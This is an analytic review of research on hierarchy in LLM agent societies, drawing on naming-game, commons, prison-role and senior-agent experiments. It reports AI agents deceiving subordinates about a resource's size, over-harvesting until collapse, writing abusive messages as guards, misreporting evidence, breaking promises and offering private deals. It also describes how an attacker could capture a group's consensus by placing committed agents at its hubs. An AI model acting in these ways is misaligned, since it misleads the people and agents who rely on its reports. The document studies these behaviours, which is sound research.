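Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found no lasting set of leaders among Moltbook's agents. Agents also barely changed what they wrote in response to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. These findings are compatible with a dense core and very unequal upvotes, because the few dominant accounts can change from week to week. Together with the village simulation, they suggest that it can be much easier for influence to concentrate in a few agents than to stay with them.

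The inequality these studies measured is real, but people may have produced some of it, and it is uncertain how much. Moltbook had little or no way to verify whether an agent or a person ran an account, and its public data don't show who cast each vote. People also create the agents and write their instructions.

There is less doubt about who is posting on Chirper.ai, an older social network for language-model agents, because a person describes each agent's personality and the platform then runs the agent. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) covers a year of its activity, with about 70,000 agents and more than 140 million posts. The follower network is scale-free, meaning that most agents have few connections and a few have very many.

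Preferential attachment can concentrate followers on a few agents, but Chirper's design may also have contributed. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) lists looking up recent trending posts among the actions that Chirper agents can choose. An agent that follows authors it finds this way makes popular authors more popular, even if it has no preference for them. To isolate the agents' own contribution, an experimenter would have to replace the trending list with a random selection of posts.

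### What concentration exposes

A group that relies on a few well-connected agents is easier to mislead through those agents. Passaro, Flint and colleagues measured this with a naming game in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026). Two connected agents each choose one of two words and succeed if they pick the same one. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and has no incentive to make the whole population agree, but populations usually settle on one word.

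Running a language model for every encounter would have been too expensive, so the researchers simulated 10,000 agents at a time using tables extracted from four models. The tables give the probability of choosing each word for every possible memory. The researchers started each population in agreement on one word, then replaced some agents with committed ones that always used the other word. They looked for the smallest committed minority that changed the population's word in at least half of the runs.

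In the most unequal network, about half of the agents had four or five connections, while the hubs, the best-connected 2.5 per cent, had 36 to 100.

| Position of the committed agents | Share of the population needed |
|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% |
| Random | 16% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% |

An attacker would therefore need about 260 agents at the hubs, compared with 1,600 at random positions. Hubs have about 55 connections on average, compared with 8.6 for the whole population. If each encounter starts with a random connection, the 2.6 per cent of agents at the hubs take up about 16 per cent of the places in all encounters. A random 16 per cent of agents take up the same share, and the least-connected 35 per cent take up slightly more. The influence of committed agents thus seems to depend on their share of the places in encounters rather than on their number.

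The researchers also found that hubs usually reached high rates of agreement slightly earlier than other agents, and kept this advantage when the program constantly changed everyone's partners. Their influence came from taking part in more encounters and didn't depend on loyal followers or better judgement.

The medians combine results that differ greatly between models and word pairs. With some words, 32 or fewer committed agents out of 10,000 could overturn a convention among agents based on Llama 3.1 70B. In other cases, almost the entire population had to be committed. The game is also much simpler than real cooperation, where agents can give reasons and check facts. And the program that generated the network created the hubs, so the experiment measures what can happen when hubs exist but doesn't test whether agents would create them.

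A hub that spreads errors may endanger a group more than one that disappears. Dochkina's groups recovered quickly when they lost a well-connected agent, because the others could take over its work. A hub that keeps repeating an error still reaches many agents, who may spread it further if they tend to build on work that already has attention. Where influence moves around, as it seems to on Moltbook, an attacker would have to keep finding the current hubs, whereas a star network has a single hub fixed by its designer.

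## What superiors do with power and how subordinates respond

In *Artificial Leviathan*, agents robbed one another less once they had a single ruler, but this is only weak evidence of how a superior treats the agents below it. In experiments that test this more directly, the designers create the positions of power and usually decide who holds them, so the results can show the effects of a hierarchy but not how one arises.

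### A shared pool with a boss or a king

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted an experiment on people by Cox, Ostrom and Walker into a simulation called SovSim. Four agents running on the same model share a pool of 120 for up to 12 rounds. Each round, an agent can take any multiple of 3 up to 30. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of 120, but if less than 12 remains, the pool collapses. Each agent earns

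payoff = amount it took / 3 + amount left in the pool / 4

In the equal version, four citizens choose at the same time. In the boss version, three workers choose first, and the boss sees what they took and can then take up to 30. A king also moves last but can take everything the three peasants leave.

Suppose the peasants take 15 each, leaving 75. If the king also takes 15, it earns 5 + 15 = 20, and the remaining 60 doubles back to 120. If the king takes all 75, it earns 25, which is 5 more in that round, but the pool collapses and all later income ends. A king that took 15 for eleven rounds and everything in the twelfth would earn 245, as long as the peasants kept taking 15. The king's choice affects the peasants' earnings in a single round even more than its own, because they earn 20 each if it takes 15 and 5 each if it takes everything.

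Borah ran each version five times with eleven models. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached round 12. In the runs shown in the last column, the king could also misreport the size of the pool to the peasants.

| Model | Equal citizens | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
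| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 95 | 65 | 27 | 13 |

Groups that reached round 12 didn't necessarily preserve the pool, because even the equal groups could also empty it in that round, when there were no later rounds to save for. Llama's citizens earned 920 between them in every run, which is exactly what four agents earn by taking 15 each for eleven rounds and 30 each in the last.

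### Moving last and taking everything

The boss version mainly tests the effect of moving last with full information, since a boss can take no more than a worker. Six of the eleven models still survived every run. The king version keeps the order of moves but removes the limit, which caused three of those six models, GPT-5, Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3, to go from surviving every run to surviving none. With GPT-4o-mini, no run reached the end even under a boss.

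The versions do not completely separate the two effects, because none has an agent that can take everything but must choose at the same time as the others. Such an agent could not wait to see how much was left, so its right to take might do less harm.

The titles could also matter, since models are trained on many stories about greedy kings. Borah reran the king version with the king renamed "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A". GPT-4o-mini still collapsed in all five runs, with its leader taking 98 per cent of what remained, and GPT-4o still survived all five. But these two models are at opposite extremes. If the title made kings somewhat greedier, the effect would hardly show in a model that already took nearly everything. GPT-5 or o3 would have been a better test.

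Five runs also give only a rough estimate of a model's survival rate. Even if the runs were independent, a model that survived all five could have a true survival rate of only about 50 per cent. Borah set the models to give their most likely answer each time, and some repeated themselves. Gemini's five runs under a king all had the same total payoff, so its perfect score is closer to one observation than five. When Borah allowed more randomness, GPT-4o's survival under a king fell from 100 to 80 per cent, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at zero.

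The main pattern is better supported than any single entry in the table because it holds across models from several companies. For nine of the eleven models, the pool lasted longer on average under a boss than under a king. For the other two, GPT-4o and Gemini, it reached the final round under both.

### How subordinates can help to empty the pool

Borah also compared the first round under a king with the original experiment on people, which included 19 groups with a human king. The published figure for the peasants is supposed to be the amount they left in the pool, but it can't be, because the average human king took more than that. The numbers fit the amount each peasant left out of the 30 it was allowed to take. On that reading, these are the average amounts taken.

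| Group | Each peasant | King |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 17.4 |
| o3 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 25.8 |
| o4-mini | 27.0 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.8 | 72.6 |

The pool could collapse because of the king, the peasants or both. GPT-4o-mini's kings only calculated which amount would yield the most in the current round. One of them took 72 of the 78 that remained, leaving too little for the pool to recover. In a separate test, the same model correctly chose a sustainable amount every time, so it could do the arithmetic but did not use it when planning as king.

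Llama's kings took 60 in the first round, which shrank the pool to 30 for the second. The peasants then took 9 each, less than before but still far too much, and this depleted the pool without the king taking anything more.

The o4-mini peasants took most of the pool before the king had moved. Peasants running on o3 and o4-mini explained in writing that the king would take whatever they left, so restraint would only benefit the king. That reasoning makes sense against a king that always takes everything, but the average o3 king took less than any of its peasants in the first round.

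The GPT-5 results show most clearly that subordinates' fear of a king can matter as much as what the king does. GPT-5 bosses took about 30 every round, the most they were allowed, but the workers took only about 9 each, so the total was 57 and the pool recovered fully. In the first round under a king, the king took slightly less than those bosses, but the peasants took nearly twice as much as the workers. If the peasants had taken 9 each, the pool would have recovered from that round too.

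Borah concludes that the dominant agent largely determines what happens to the pool. The evidence is a strong correlation (−0.86) between the average share of the remaining pool that leaders took per round played and how long the pool lasted. Some of this link is automatic, because a king that takes everything in round one has an average share of 100 per cent and a survival time of one round. The correlation also leaves out how the peasants responded. Human judges who read samples of the agents' reasoning classed o3's kings as concerned for the group in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 62 per cent for its peasants. In o3 at least, the difference in power seems to have made peasants more defensive without making kings more selfish.

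The comparison with people makes GPT-4o look too generous. The human groups played only once, so a human king gave up money by leaving anything in the pool, whereas a GPT-4o king in round one had a reason to leave some for the eleven rounds that followed. GPT-4o's last round is a fairer comparison, and its kings took about 75 in that round, roughly four times the human average. One king's stated reason was that there was no longer any need to consider sustainability. The kings' earlier restraint therefore looks more like planning for later rounds than consideration for the peasants.

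#### Kings that misreport the pool

When kings could announce a false size for the pool, the six models in Borah's main comparison did so in 108 of 115 rounds. They usually understated the size, which encourages peasants to take less. This is weak evidence of a tendency to deceive, because the prompt told the king that its figure "does not need to match the true pool value" and asked for its "strategy". The peasants also knew the figure might be false.

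A king that misreported the pool was not always trying to take more. One o3 king announced 80 when the pool held 120, and took nothing. Its stated reason was to preserve the resource. A GPT-4o king announced 100 for the same pool and took 60.

Across the six models, letting the king misreport shortened the pool's life by only 0.7 rounds, a difference that could be due to chance. It did increase the king's share and make payoffs less equal. Most pools already collapsed quickly under a truthful king, so lying could not make them collapse much sooner. But Gemini survived every run under a truthful king and none when the king could lie.

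### Guards and prisoners

In the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, students played guards and prisoners until the researchers stopped the study because of the guards' abuse. Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, gave the same roles to pairs of LLM agents. The guard had to maintain order and control, while the prisoner tried either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. In each conversation, the guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine.

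The researchers ran 2,000 conversations with five open models, all far less capable than today's best. Mixtral failed in 73 per cent of its conversations and Mistral in 91 per cent, often because an agent started to play the other agent's role. The analysis therefore covers 993 valid conversations from Llama 3, Command R and Orca 2.

The prisoner's goal had the largest effect on whether it succeeded. Llama prisoners who wanted yard time got it in 65 per cent of conversations. Those who wanted to escape succeeded in 3 per cent, and in 91 per cent they never tried to persuade the guard. Among prisoners of all three models that did try, the odds of success were about nine times higher for yard time than for escape. A respectful guard raised the odds, and an abusive one cut them by about three quarters. Successful persuasion usually happened within the prisoner's first three messages.

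The researchers measured abuse with software that detects toxic, harassing or violent language. The share of toxic messages was about 38 percentage points higher when the guard was assigned an "abusive" personality instead of a "respectful" one, but only about 8 points higher when the prisoner was rebellious instead of peaceful. Guards also wrote more toxic messages than prisoners in nearly every setting, and one agent's toxicity rarely predicted the toxicity of the other's next message. The abuse therefore came mainly from the instructions given to the guard and did not usually build up through retaliation.

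Campedelli and colleagues also suggest that a submissive prisoner may encourage abuse, because peaceful prisoners appeared to receive more of it than prisoners with no assigned personality. But prisoners without a personality only met guards without one, so the comparison changes the guard as well as the prisoner and can't support this claim.

Their most important claim for the study of hierarchy is that abuse appeared even when neither agent had an assigned personality. By the reported effects, abuse in these pairs was 28 to 36 percentage points lower than in pairs with an abusive guard, and only 2 to 10 points higher than in pairs with a respectful one. A guard with no assigned personality therefore behaved much more like a respectful guard than an abusive one.

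Even the prompt without a personality describes a prison and tells the guard to keep control. An agent could write harsh messages because it has power over the prisoner, or because prison guards in stories often talk that way. The study doesn't include a conversation between two prisoners in the same prison, which would help to distinguish these explanations. The results also call for caution because in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tested LLM agents on classic effects from psychology, some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and a single sentence about an agent's persona could erase or reverse an effect. Mentioning the Stanford experiment made little difference in the prison study, though a model might recognise the experiment from the guards and prisoners alone.

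Campedelli and colleagues' 2025 journal version of the study keeps the main conclusions about personas and abuse. *Algorithmic Authority* (2026) examines how much differences in persona change the effect of the same roles.

### Superiors that judge other agents' work

In many practical systems, several subagents work on parts of a task, and a senior agent turns their reports into the final answer. The senior agent can ignore what the subagents found, which is a different kind of power from taking their food or insulting them into obedience.

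*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models in 12,392 runs. Its benchmark, RI-Bench, uses real cases from three institutions. The researchers prepared the subordinates' material in advance so they could change one feature of a case while keeping the rest the same.

One agent acts as an area chair at a scientific conference and has to weigh reviews by the quality of their arguments. It reads a paper and four reviews, then makes a recommendation to a program chair, a second agent that reads the same material and decides. In the hardest version, three vague reviews oppose the real conference's decision and one detailed review supports it.

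In court, a judge has to verify what lawyers claim. One side's argument contains a false statement about the history of the case, such as what a lower court decided, and the files contain the correct record. In a parliamentary inquiry, a committee chair has to report evidence along with its limitations. Two witnesses each make a claim with two qualifications, such as a small sample or a short study period.

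The table gives each model's failure rates when the prompt contained only its role and task.

| Model | Followed the vague majority | Repeated the false statement | Dropped both qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 0% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 3% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 2% | 48% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% | 7% | 65% |
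| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 4% | 60% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 5% | 57% |

The last column covers only the claims that a report cited. The models seem to handle a clear contradiction in the record much better than a question of judgement. But the court cases are real ones from the US Supreme Court, so a model could also have learned the correct history in training.

The first column overstates the majority's influence. When the same models read only the paper, they disagreed with the conference's decision 31 per cent of the time, so they would often have reached the majority's verdict without seeing a review. The reviews raised that rate by about 17 percentage points on average, with no increase for Claude Opus 5 and a 47-point increase for GLM-5.3. Removing the reviewers' numerical scores hardly changed the result, so the models were responding to the position each reviewer argued for.

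The rates for dropped qualifications depend heavily on who judges them. Three people who labelled the same sample put the overall rate between 14 and 85 per cent, although their majority labels gave a rate that agreed with the software's figure of 47 per cent. The column is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a senior agent misreports evidence.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare these results with results from the same tasks outside a hierarchy. A model might drop qualifications from any long summary, whatever its rank. The results therefore show that senior agents often neglect their duties, but not that rank causes the neglect. Rank still affects the consequences, because the senior agent's text replaces everyone else's.

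### Which limits on superiors worked

Designers can restrict a superior's actions, remind it of its duties or let others hold it to account. The strongest evidence is for a restriction in SovSim, where limiting the leader to 30 raised average survival from 4.5 to 8.2 rounds across the six models in the main comparison.

The limit works partly by giving subordinates a chance to compensate. Three workers can keep the pool full by taking 9 each, even if the boss always takes 30. Under a king, the peasants can't guarantee that anything will be left, however little they take. But protecting the pool does not make the outcome fair. In a typical round under GPT-5's bosses, the boss earned 25.75 and each worker 18.75, because the workers took less to make up for what the boss took. A limit of 15 would have stopped the boss from taking more than an equal share of a full pool, but Borah tested only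 one limit.

Reminders had a smaller and less reliable effect. Xie and colleagues reran their cases with a short list of the role's duties in the prompt. The average rate of following a vague majority fell from 48 to 28 per cent, and the rate of dropping both qualifications fell from 47 to 33 per cent. Judges openly corrected the false statement in 25 per cent of rulings, up from 9 per cent. But Claude Opus 5, already the best at weighing reviews and keeping qualifications, hardly improved on either, and Qwen3.5 dropped qualifications as often as before.

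Some of the improvement could come from a general reluctance to agree with the majority. In a control version, where the majority's reviews were detailed and the lone dissent was vague, agreement with the majority fell from 99 to 91 per cent after the reminder. Telling a superior to use its own judgement can therefore also make it less likely to follow good advice. The program chair's list also told it to override a recommendation that "merely tallies votes", which nearly describes the failure being tested.

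Adding a second superior rarely changed the decision. Without the reminder, the program chair reached the same decision as the area chair in 933 of 944 cases with a vague majority. With the reminder, it agreed in 891 of 939, even though it was instructed to decide independently. The two agents used the same model and read the same files, so they were likely to make the same mistakes. Subordinates may not be a dependable check either, since Vijjini and colleagues found that agents complied slightly more often with harmful requests when these came from a superior.

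#### Managers who can punish and face elections

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of holding a superior to account. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The program multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each contributed token returns 0.32 to its giver and 1.6 to the group as a whole. A manager sees how much each agent gave and can spend tokens to punish or reward individual agents. Groups with an elected manager vote every five rounds on who should be manager.

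Managers' power to punish may have added very little to cooperation among the least cooperative models. Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16 per cent of cases without a manager and in all cases with one, but in this comparison only the agents with a manager could talk to one another. In another experiment, talking alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5 to 95 per cent.

Comparing mixed-model groups is fairer, because all of these groups could talk. With an elected manager, cooperation was 99 to 100 per cent. Without one, it was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every group that included Qwen Plus, the least cooperative model, and half a point lower in the group that didn't. A superior with limited powers can therefore help a group when some members would otherwise contribute nothing. *PAVE* (2026) describes an earlier result that fits this, in which groups with elected leaders had higher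 welfare and survived longer than leaderless ones. SovSim's leaders could not help in a comparable way because they could only take from the pool.

Elections rarely removed a manager. Groups running on a single model kept the same manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed managers in 8.3 per cent of elections. Seyedin and colleagues treat this as a failure of democracy, but it could also mean that the voters were satisfied, because most of these groups were cooperating almost fully. An experimenter who wanted to test whether elections limit a bad superior would need to install one that punishes cooperative agents and see whether they vote it out.

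Agents running on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok offered private deals only when managers earned a salary of 5 tokens a round. With the salary, Qwen's agents went from 12 deals per 100 turns to 26, and only GPT-4o's offered none. Hiding who had imposed a punishment also led most models to break more promises about their contributions, although GPT-4o's rate rose only from 0 to 2.4 per cent. Unpaid managers who punish openly therefore seem less likely to encourage bargaining for office and broken promises, even if elections seldom replace them.
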